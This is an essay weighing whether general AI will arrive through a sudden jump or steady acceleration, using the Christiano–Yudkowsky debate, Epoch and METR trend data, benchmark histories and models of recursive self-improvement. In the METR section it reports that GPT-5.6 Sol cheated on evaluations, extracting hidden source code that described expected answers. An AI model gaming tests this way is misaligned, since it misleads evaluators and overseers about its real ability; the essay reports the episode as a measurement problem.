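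Epoch is cautious about what caused the acceleration, because around the same time companies also started using more compute to run their models and relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the data don't prove that the trend changed suddenly. The fourth measure, from a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models. The three measures that did speed up lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

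Has progress become smoother since then? We can compare how far the record-setting models were from each of Epoch's lines:

| | Models without reasoning | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March 2023 to February 2025 | September 2024 to June 2026 |
| Record-setting models | 10 | 13 |
| Progress per year | 6 points | 14 points |
| Largest distance from the line | 3.2 points | 2.2 points |
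| The same distance in time | 6 months | 8 weeks |

Progress looks about three times as smooth when measured in time, but only slightly smoother when measured in points. Most of the improvement in time comes from the steeper line. If a new model repeated o1-preview's gain of 5.8 points in twelve weeks today, it would be only about two months ahead of the line. The comparison also makes both periods look smoother than they were, because Epoch fitted each line to the same models we are comparing with it. GPT-6 Astra is a fairer test because it came out after the line ends. It was 1.7 points above the extended line, or about six weeks ahead.

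So AI has followed its trend closely since late 2024, but the trend is more than twice as steep as before. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) similarly assume that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as compute and research effort grow gradually, but assume no limit on progress per calendar year. If they are right, researchers can test safety methods on existing models and adapt them for somewhat stronger ones, although they may have very little time to do it.

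### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in a more intuitive unit: the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in software, and give AI models the same tasks. They fit a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always much shorter.

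METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months, or eightfold growth a year, which is another change of slope. Even at the slower rate, ten years of progress would multiply the horizon by about 145,000, so the ten-year threshold is no more useful here than on the index.

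METR's task set includes few long tasks, which limits what this measure can detect. It contained only 14 tasks of eight hours or more until a January 2026 update raised the number to 31. Once a model can do nearly all of them, METR cannot easily tell whether it is two months or two years ahead of the trend. A jump would therefore be hardest to detect among the strongest models, where it would matter most.

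Cheating by models has also made their horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, so a change in how cheating is scored could look like a change in ability.

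*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. But models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

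The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete in real work are much shorter than METR's trend suggests. By his reading, OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than that trend would predict. This is a good reason not to treat the horizon as a measure of how much work AI can take over. It is weaker evidence about ability, because employees choose what to give a model. If they hand over messier work as models improve, the success rate can stay flat.

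### Scores that shoot up

Scores on individual benchmarks have moved much more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar puzzle environments and measures how efficiently it learns to solve them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored the best model at about 0.5% at launch in March 2026. The record was about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September.

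Much of the last step came from a change of harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages what it sees and remembers. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers could not use, but 62.7% with the foundation's neutral one. A better harness can be a real improvement for users, but only the 62.7% score can be fairly compared with earlier models' scores.

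Even the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% looks more sudden than it was, because of the S-shape. A steadily improving model spends a long time near 0%, rushes through the middle, and then slows down near 100%. We can undo this by converting each score p into log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which rise in a straight line when ability does:

| Date | Best score on the neutral harness | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
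| July 2026 | 30% | −0.8 |
| September 2026 | 62.7% | 0.5 |

The log-odds rose by about one unit a month in both periods, fast enough to take a score from 5% to 95% in six months. By this measure, Astra continued the earlier trend, although Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called its performance a "meaningful step change". But three points can't establish a trend, and small errors in a score near zero make a big difference to its log-odds.

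FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, changed in a different way. The best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, but in between Epoch corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43. Its corrections affected 42% of the problems across all tiers of FrontierMath. Faulty problems may have held down the early scores, but they can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the full set would have been less than 9% on the sound ones. The rise amounts to about half a unit of log-odds a month.

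The choice of metric can also hide progress. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. In the company's own comparison, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), it scored only 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional assignments, but at less than a third of the cost. A graph of scores would show the small gain but not the large drop in the cost of doing the same work.

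### Sudden abilities and smooth scaling

When developers train larger models, one basic measure of performance improves very regularly. This is the loss, which is the average error a model makes when predicting the next piece of text. It roughly follows a scaling law of the form

loss = L + k × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, L is the error that no amount of compute can remove, and k and α are constants. Yet people often find that a larger model can suddenly do something that smaller ones could not, such as long addition.

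Both can happen at once, by the same arithmetic as in the self-driving car example. Suppose an answer has 20 parts and counts as correct only if all are right. If the parts are independent, raising the accuracy on each part from 80% to 90%, 95% and then 99% raises the share of correct answers from 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%. The same progress therefore looks steady when researchers give partial credit and more sudden when they count only fully correct answers.

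Researchers disagree about which of these to believe. Sceptics say that sudden abilities are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. That explains many cases, so a forecaster with a finer measure could often predict an ability before it appears. But, as with the car, the sudden change may still be what matters to users, and a finer measure helps only if someone has thought of the task in advance. Smooth loss alone doesn't show which abilities will appear at which level.

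Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2021 when he asked how Christiano would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether any such metric would capture the qualitative change many people felt. Christiano wanted to discuss a specific application instead, and added that spending a hundred times more was "a lot more money". His point was that a large change in output is less surprising when it follows a large change in input. That is fair, but someone who knew GPT-3's budget would still not have known what the model could do.

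### Did a few ideas produce most of the gains?

AI progress also depends on better algorithms, which let developers reach the same performance with less compute. An earlier study estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where that gain came from.

They first replaced the components of a small modern language model one at a time with older versions, and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the changes they tested were worth less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. The separate estimates multiplied to a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold. Even counting other innovations from the literature, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, far short of 22,000.

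They then compared two designs at different scales. The older design, the LSTM, reads text in order and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The newer one, the transformer, dates from 2017 and can look directly at any earlier part of the text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute developers were using in 2017 gives the transformer a 77-fold advantage.

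The advantage grows because the two designs have different scaling laws. Suppose the removable part of the loss falls as C^(−a) for the LSTM and C^(−b) for the transformer, with b larger than a. The factor by which the transformer reduces the compute required is then

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

If a is 80% of b, for example, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the transformer's advantage about four times larger. So one invention can produce steady "algorithmic progress" for years because developers keep training bigger models. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the measured rate of progress therefore depends on which old algorithm one compares against.

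The other important change was in how developers divide compute between making a model larger and training it on more text. Influential advice from 2020 put too much into size. In 2022 researchers found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues accounts for a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. The move to transformers contributes 352-fold and the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold. Together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, with the transformer alone accounting for about 72%.

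At first sight this is bad news for Christiano, who had guessed that big jumps account for only about 10% of progress on important algorithms. It looks like a heavy-tailed distribution, with one giant and many small improvements. But he was also making a claim about timing, and there he does better. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, we can express each innovation as the time it would take to get the same benefit from more compute:

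| Innovation | Gain in efficiency | Equivalent growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Typical component change | less than 2-fold | less than 6 months |
| Chinchilla correction, at 2023 scale | 3.7-fold | about 11 months |
| Transformer, at 2017 scale | 77-fold | about 3 years |

The transformer was a large innovation that came when the field was much smaller. The innovations that followed were mostly of the kind Christiano described in 2021, which a developer could match with a modest increase in compute. The estimates are rough because Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), tiny by current standards, and extrapolated a long way from them. They also assumed that developers had followed the 2020 advice, which is unclear for many models.

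Their study ends in 2023, before reasoning models, which fit Christiano's account less well. The field was no longer small in 2024, but a new way of training models more than doubled the rate of progress on the index. Reasoning models still need a lot of compute to train and run, but the new method let companies use that compute much more effectively. A forecaster who assumed that a new idea helps only as much as a modest increase in compute would have greatly underestimated progress.

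### How long does a leader stay ahead?

If one group could make an innovation-style leap, we would expect it to hold a long lead. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days. Seventeen more models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, o1 led the longest, at 98 days. Epoch counts a model as the new leader if it beats the top score by any amount, even one smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so some of these lead changes may not be real.

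These figures count models, and a new leading model often comes from the company that already led. By the dates in Epoch's September table, the lead passed from one company to another only nine times, and OpenAI held it for about 86% of the days between GPT-4's release and Fable 5's. So AI has had a fairly persistent leader, but its lead has been short enough for others to pass it occasionally. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. It also finds that models whose weights anyone can download have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026.

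The new method behind o1 also spread quickly. In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. It scored 139.7, almost four points above o1-preview. In a less crowded field, OpenAI might have kept its lead for much longer. This is perhaps the best evidence for Christiano in the recent data, although it shows that money shortens leads, not that it prevents jumps.

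All these comparisons use models that companies have released or let others test. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a heavily redacted METR report from November 2026 that used information from inside Anthropic. METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

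Anthropic's public scores fit this fairly well. They rose about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5. The overall frontier didn't accelerate in the same way, partly because Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI.

Adding Anthropic's unreleased models to the graph also turns an apparent step into a steeper slope. With public models alone, thezvi writes, one could argue that Anthropic made a single step with its Mythos model and otherwise continued at the old rate. Park and Magee warned that gaps in older technological records can similarly make continuous progress look like a jump, and the warning applies to any company that releases only some of its models.

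## Could general AI be an exception?

Detailed knowledge of a technology can justify departing from the base rate of sudden jumps. By 1940, a physicist who understood fission had good reason to expect an enormous leap in explosive power, despite the history of gunpowder. Yudkowsky thinks he has similar reasons to expect a leap in general AI, which concern how human intelligence evolved, how little an incomplete mind can do, whether AI will improve itself, and ideas that nobody has had yet.

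### Human evolution

Humans and chimpanzees shared a common ancestor recently by evolutionary standards, but only humans have been to the Moon. If fairly small changes to an ape's brain made that much difference, a small change to an AI program might make a similar difference.

In the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky attributed the rapid growth of our ancestors' brains to better algorithms, which made extra brain tissue useful enough to outweigh its drawbacks. His main evidence is that other animals did not develop this way. An elephant's brain weighs three or four times as much as a human's, and large dinosaurs could have supported a bigger brain more easily than a small ape could. If size were enough, he argued, some large animal should have become intelligent long before us. On this view, an AI company with vast data centres might be like the elephant, with plenty of hardware but something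 important missing. Supplying the missing part would suddenly make all that hardware much more useful.

Christiano guessed that the difference between humans and chimpanzees is mostly the number of neurons, along with small structural changes like those already happening in other primates. Elephants also have big brains, but he said they need them mostly to operate big bodies. Chimpanzees were already exceptionally clever animals, and it would be an odd coincidence if their intelligence and that of humans had unrelated causes. Brains had also been growing faster and faster in both primates and birds, so whatever made larger brains useful must have appeared well before humans did.

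Cotra and Yudkowsky disagreed less than it first appeared. Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued for better algorithms somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not for a major improvement between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his view did not require one so late. He expected about 95% of what separated hominids from dinosaurs to have been present in the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. This makes a late, decisive invention less central to his case, but does not explain why an ape with nearly all the machinery had so little effect on the world.

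AI Impacts answers that evolution was not selecting for the things humans are good at. A chimpanzee gains little from a talent for physics, so there was no selection pressure to produce mediocre physicists first. AI companies do have a reason to build mediocre AI physicists, because they can sell them. AI Impacts also suggests that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and the sharing of inventions. Christiano accepted in *Takeoff speeds* that his case would be undermined if evolution had been selecting mainly for technological ability, because the difference between chimpanzees and humans would then show that tripling a brain's size, with a little adjustment, can transform what it can do.

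Some of this can be investigated. If Yudkowsky is right, many genes affecting the brain's circuitry, and not just its size, changed while hominid brains were expanding, and geneticists may be able to date those changes. Christiano's view predicts that human abilities are roughly what one would expect from the abilities of other primates and their neuron counts. He estimated that this would put a chimpanzee about four standard deviations below the human average, at an IQ of around 40. Yudkowsky objected that people with such scores may mostly have damaged brains, which would make them poor evidence about a scaled-down human. It would also help to know how much a single human without any culture can do that an ape cannot.

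For AI, we can check more directly whether size helps. Shah and colleagues cite work showing that language models improved smoothly as developers increased compute, model size and data, in trends spanning six orders of magnitude. Today's AI therefore differs from an elephant in the way that matters most to Yudkowsky's argument. Another algorithm could still make size help far more, but that is a separate claim, and human evolution supports it only weakly.

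### Is an incomplete AI nearly useless?

Yudkowsky's example of a self-replicating organism generalises the puzzle about apes. An artificial bacterium with 95% of its parts does not reproduce at all, rather than reproducing at 95% of the normal rate. He thought AI systems in 2021 were less useful than a human civilisation for a similar reason, because they were less complete and less self-contained.

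Christiano replied that we can measure how well an AI makes further AI progress without human help, and that he expected this ability to improve gradually, like other abilities. He saw no reason for the progress made by an AI working without people to jump from almost nothing to very fast.

In practice, people can also supply the missing parts. Suppose AI does a share s of the work of AI research and does it k times as fast as people, while people do the rest at their usual speed. If no part can be skipped, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

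1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

With k = 100, this gives:

| Share of the work done by AI | Overall speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 95% | 17 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Yudkowsky is partly right, since the last 5% of the work brings a sixfold gain. But an AI that does 95% of the work has already made research 17 times faster, whereas 95% of a bacterium does nothing. An incomplete general AI would resemble the incomplete bacterium only if it lacked something that people could not add. AI Impacts gives an example of this, a computer that reacts quickly but cannot drive safely. A human driver cannot make use of its speed. AI research seems easier to divide up than driving, because a researcher can hand over one experiment and check the result.

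Cotra framed the remaining disagreement in terms of how long a given AI would need to improve itself to an extremely powerful level without any people. Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that GPT-3 could never do this. She thought Yudkowsky expected the time needed to drop from infinity to a fairly small number as AI advanced, while Christiano expected it to drop to a large number and then shrink. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

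Christiano guessed that the time an AI needs for the job might halve each year. Two years is about 13 halvings away from two hours, so an AI that needed two years would come about 13 years before one that needed two hours, and would have plenty of time to finish first. Yudkowsky agreed that the two-year AI would come first, but did not accept that the gap would clearly be more than two years. Nobody would collect the early data for Christiano's graph because, as he said himself, building a very slow self-improving AI would be a big engineering project with a useless result. Forecasters would have to rely on related measures, such as how much of a laboratory's research AI can do with supervision.

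A sharp threshold does not have to cause a sudden change, either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes AI's contribution to its own development with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number depends on how strong the feedback is relative to how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, the effects of each improvement grow over successive development cycles, and below 1 they fade.

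In the simplest version of this idea, an improvement that leads to 0.9 further improvements in the next cycle produces about ten in total before the process dies out. At 0.99 the total is a hundred, and at 1 it has no limit. But someone watching might notice very little as this number passes 1. Five cycles after an improvement, its effect has shrunk to 0.6 times its original size if the number is 0.9, and has grown to 1.6 times if the number is 1.1. The paper concludes that AI could enter the self-amplifying regime before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can also be rapid outside it.

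The atomic bomb is a misleading comparison. A nuclear chain reaction also has a threshold of 1, but each generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second, so crossing the threshold has an immediate effect. As long as a cycle of AI development takes months, people have some time to react after crossing the same threshold, although they may not know that they have crossed it.

### Fast progress without a break

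Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, is probably the best-known reason to expect general AI to arrive suddenly. Christiano expects it to make progress very fast, but without a jump. In his scenario, AI output doubles every year for several years, until AI takes over the research. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three, and so on.

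These shorter doublings add up to one year (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …), so output would grow without limit within a year of the takeover if nothing stopped it. No single step is larger than a doubling, but someone who measured progress only once a year could record eleven doublings at once. Since the old trend was one doubling a year, AI Impacts' formula would give a ten-year jump.

Christiano considered this the most extreme version that seemed plausible, and he thought it rather unlikely. It assumes that AI simply replaces human researchers, and that earlier AI had little physical effect on the economy. He expected people and AI to work faster together than AI would alone, which would spread the acceleration over a longer period.

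How quickly the doublings shorten depends on the strength of the feedback. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model it using algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when developers need half as much compute to train a model of the same ability. If chips and human labour stay fixed, then in the simplest case

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^E

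E is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Here it has two parts. Better algorithms directly affect how hard the next improvement is to find, and they also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search:

E = direct effect + (effect of A on capability × effect of capability on research)

If E stays constant, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before:

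| E | Length of each new doubling | If the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | growth keeps slowing |
| 1 | the same | one doubling a year |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | unlimited growth within 7.7 years |
| 2 | half as long | unlimited growth within 2 years |

Christiano's sequence corresponds to E = 2, which is very strong feedback. The table also supports Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that self-improvement should either peter out or explode, because steady growth needs exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. But the table gives no reason to expect a break. If E rises slowly from 0.8 to 1.2, growth slows more and more gradually, then begins to speed up.

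E is also unlikely to stay constant. Researchers may run short of data, chips for experiments, or people for the tasks that AI does badly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish a self-sustaining acceleration, which may be temporary, from an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. They also point out that automating all AI research would not guarantee either. Even a fully automated laboratory will slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

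### How strong is the feedback now?

AI Impacts was unconvinced by the feedback argument because positive feedback loops are common but very rarely become powerful enough to dominate the world. It said it would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models suggested very fast growth. Quantitative models now exist, but they do not yet give a clear answer.

With AI doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would accelerate if the returns to research, r, were above 1. Here r measures how much extra effort helps relative to how quickly ideas become harder to find. Shah and colleagues report an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. That suggests progress would slow down, but 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away. In computer vision and several other areas of software, the middle estimates were above 1, but the difference was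 not statistically significant. The calculation also treats research as pure thought, so it exaggerates the acceleration if laboratories need chips for experiments. It may understate the acceleration if they keep buying more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI progress speeds up AI research at today's laboratories, where AI does only part of the work. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Using companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising.

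Compounding widens the gap between 9% and 15% per point. If the index rises by 14 points in a year, roughly the recent pace, productivity multiplies by about 3.3 at 9% and by about seven at 15%. But both percentages are rough. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

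AI has taken over research tasks in stages, which fits Christiano's expectation of a gradual rise. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote their own code until about 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files.

AI may take over more research tasks without speeding up research much at first. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only a third faster. AI's share of the work can therefore rise rapidly well before the rate of progress rises as sharply. This delay could still be short. Shah and colleagues cite a model with a median of three years between AI being able to do 20% of human cognitive work and being able to do nearly all of it.

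### A missing idea

All of these measurements are of the present kind of AI, so they would be of little use if general AI came from a different kind. In 2021 Rob Bensinger asked his colleagues to suppose that an algorithm unlike current approaches was within reach, and that it could do scientific reasoning about as well as a person without much compute. A small group might find it, and the world would already have an enormous number of chips to run it on. Yudkowsky expected something like this. He did not think that just making existing networks larger would lead to AGI, and he guessed that it would take at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four.

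AI Impacts mentions two reasons to think that intelligence might be simple. Evolution found it relatively quickly, and the mental moves needed for Go might be most of those needed for many other intellectual tasks. It replies that people have invented many simple things before, and large jumps have still been rare. To expect one here, we would need evidence that intelligence is unusually simple even compared with other inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

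Carl Shulman already expected AI's help with research to produce wildly accelerating progress. He further objected that expecting a huge leap from one new algorithm, without weaker predecessors, adds a "separate, additional miracle" at exactly the same time. Computer scientists have explored a great many ideas, and he thought the value had been spread across enough of them for the gains to average out.

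The history of deep learning partly supports both sides. Yudkowsky considered it a big insight that researchers could train networks with many layers if they kept the signals from exploding or dying away. Christiano saw this as an accumulation of smaller ideas from different places, including better starting values, new activation functions and connections that skip layers. Yudkowsky agreed that these inventions had mostly not brought their inventors huge immediate gains, with the transformer as a possible exception. So even an idea he considered fundamental took time and many additions to show its value.

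A better design can also look unimpressive until someone uses it at a large enough scale. Shah and colleagues note that transformers overtook the older convolutional networks in image recognition only when researchers trained them on far more than a million images. A small group that discovered the next such design might therefore have a mediocre prototype, as Christiano's view predicts. That would be less reassuring than it was for aeroplanes, because the Wright brothers' successors had to build an industry, whereas a large AI company could try the new design on chips it already owns.

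Shah and colleagues think a rival to the current approach is unlikely to take over soon. Companies have invested heavily in chips and staff suited to existing methods, and they have less reason to fund alternatives while those methods keep working. Shah and colleagues also know of no alternative that comes close to matching existing methods. They acknowledge that rising costs could make a cheaper method more attractive, and that science has had many paradigm shifts.

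These are good reasons to think that a new approach will be slow to appear, but they also imply that few people are working on one. Christiano's own argument implies that jumps are most likely in neglected areas. If a new approach did succeed, the surprise might be larger because investment is concentrated on current methods. Christiano's usual answer is that investors would back the new approach while it was still behind current methods, but this answer is weakest when the approach is least familiar to them.

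### What two reviews concluded

AI Impacts reviewed about a dozen arguments for a jump near AGI and found none convincing, though it called the question open. Several of the arguments apply to technology in general. For example, one argument is that a company with one human-level AI can quickly make many copies, but this is true of any software, and a new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. AI Impacts concludes that copying can amplify a jump but cannot easily create one.

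Another argument is that smooth technical progress might cross a threshold at which the technology's value jumps. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. If the best guns reach only 100 metres per second, manufacturers will spend heavily to reach 500, until the cost uses up most of the extra value. Bullet speed may then jump without a jump in value for money. This requires manufacturers to know about the threshold, so value for money could still jump at a threshold nobody expects, such as a level of reasoning at which many abilities improve together.

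The review dates from about 2018, and part of its case has weakened since. It called the base rate of large jumps extremely low at a time when the project had verified only around five jumps of more than ten years' progress. The later survey found 63 of that size, although it had searched for them. AI Impacts also said it would expect more jumps around AGI if recent AI progress included a substantial jump on a metric people were already trying to improve. AlphaFold2 and the first reasoning models are plausible candidates by the standards of a fast-moving field, but neither is clearly a ten-year jump.

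Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 review, using newer evidence. They found that average scores across many tasks are fairly predictable from compute. In one study, forecasts for ten times as much compute were wrong by up to 20 percentage points. Individual tasks are less predictable, but they found only a few in the literature where a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. The two examples they give both involved roughly ten times as much training compute or more. They take threshold effects more seriously than the other arguments for a jump, but expect them to have little impact because jumps are rare in other fields that also have thresholds.

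This is not fully independent confirmation, because they rely on Grace and Christiano for the base rate and many of the theoretical arguments. Their evidence about scaling is new, but it mostly shows what happens when developers enlarge a familiar kind of model. They say a large enough change of paradigm would create new problems to which the historical record might not apply.

Their claim also covers only progress relative to inputs, not progress over calendar time. If AI begins to do the research, its labour counts as an input. If a million AI researchers did ten years' worth of work in one year, progress could be smooth relative to effort even though a decade of progress happened in a year. Shah and colleagues accept that automated research could well cause a large jump in progress over calendar time.

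They hope to keep up by also using AI for safety research, so that preparing for new systems speeds up along with building them. That requires AI to become good at both kinds of research at about the same time. But AI may well learn to speed up capabilities research first, because developers can often test automatically whether a new training method works, while it is harder to check whether a safety argument is sound.

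## What did the two sides expect in 2021, and what has happened since?

Christiano and Yudkowsky both wanted to record forecasts that could be checked later, but they had trouble finding any they disagreed about. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that both expected steady growth, but Yudkowsky expected it to last only until everybody suddenly died, so their forecasts would match until then. Christiano offered to bet on benchmark scores, wages, robotics, the size of industries or any other number. Yudkowsky mostly declined, because he would have extended the trend too.

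They did eventually name some signs that would suggest they were living in one world or the other. Christiano and colleagues record these:

| Sign | Who named it | Which view it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on a single AGI project passes $50 billion | Yudkowsky | Christiano's, weakly |
| Such spending reaches $10 trillion | Yudkowsky | Christiano's, strongly |
| The AI business grows slowly | Christiano | Yudkowsky's |
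| AI looks very capable but adds little value | Christiano | Yudkowsky's |
| Benchmark scores break sharply above their trends | Cotra | Yudkowsky's |
| AI passes through the human range faster and faster | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky's |
| AI needs a major new architecture to pass as smart for an hour | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky's |
| A company prepares to build a factory that can copy itself | Yudkowsky | Christiano's |

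Cotra's sign has partly appeared, because the frontier has risen more than twice as fast since reasoning models arrived. But Christiano had allowed for perhaps one innovation in any important task worth as much as a model ten times larger, so a single break of this kind is only weak evidence against his view.

### Spending

Yudkowsky said he would start to be surprised if AGI attracted more investment than a single chip factory owned by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. He thought an outside observer should begin to suspect that Christiano was right if investment passed $50 billion. He guessed that spending of $10 trillion was about 20 times more likely on Christiano's view than on his own.

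Christiano thought $100 billion was only a slightly high estimate of what somebody would spend on a single model. He guessed that the whole effort, including chip manufacturing, data centres and research, would cost about $10 trillion. He gave that figure after seeing Yudkowsky's, so the two estimates are not independent.

Whether anyone has passed $50 billion depends on what counts as a project. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture with several partners that intended to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years. That is ten times Yudkowsky's figure, but the plan covered many sites, and the data centres also serve paying customers. No company is known to have spent $50 billion on training one model.

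Industry-wide spending is better compared with Christiano's $10 trillion. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up from $410 billion in 2025. Not all of this is for AI, but even if it were, the two years together would come to about a ninth of $10 trillion. At the 2026 rate, the four companies would need another twelve years to reach the total. If their spending kept growing by 77% a year, they would reach it in 2030, but would have to spend about $7 trillion that year.

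This is only mild evidence for Christiano, because Yudkowsky had said that nothing he knew for sure ruled out even $50 billion, and that he would not be shocked if AGI turned out to be "a gigantic megaproject".

### Revenue and usefulness

Christiano expected the AI business to grow to "absurd levels quite fast", and said that low growth would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky, whose view was compatible with a small AI business. The business has since grown quickly. Sherwood News reported in 2026 that, according to OpenAI's finance chief, the company's annualised revenue had risen from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios put it near $70 billion in September. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

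These figures are unaudited, and Axios relied on unnamed sources and Reuters on a single one. Annualised revenue also overstates what a growing company has actually earned, because it scales a recent month or quarter up to a year. Even if OpenAI's true figure were half of what Axios reported, it would still be nearly six times the 2024 level. But the two companies' highest figures add up to only about 0.1% of world output.

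Christiano's other sign was AI that "looks really smart" without adding much value, and the evidence on this fits his view less well. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on a Census question whose wording had not changed. That rise is fairly quick, but nearly four in five firms still did not use AI.

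Programming is a good test, because regulators hardly restrict it and AI is unusually good at it. In September 2026, MIT Sloan described a study in which the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. In 2021, Yudkowsky had said that ten times as many programmers would not raise world output much, though he thought he could easily be wrong. Cotra had expected large gains in this sort of industry, where companies can use AI internally without needing permission.

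The gap between code and releases may exist because testing software, deciding what to build and finding customers have sped up less than writing code, so it does not establish Yudkowsky's belief that AI lacks some essential ingredient. Yudkowsky also expected the economy to refuse most of what AI could offer, but customers are paying for it on this scale. Revenue is therefore fairly clear evidence for Christiano's view, while measured output leaves the question open.

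### From beginner to beyond the best

Yudkowsky made what he called a weak general prediction that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to beating every human at it. He thought this had already happened with Go compared with chess. Christiano replied that in both games the climb from strong amateur to best human had taken decades, and that he expected it to take years for the tasks they were now discussing. Yudkowsky expected them to interpret the data differently once somebody collected it. He would say the times were shortening as he had predicted, and Christiano would say they were shortening on trend.

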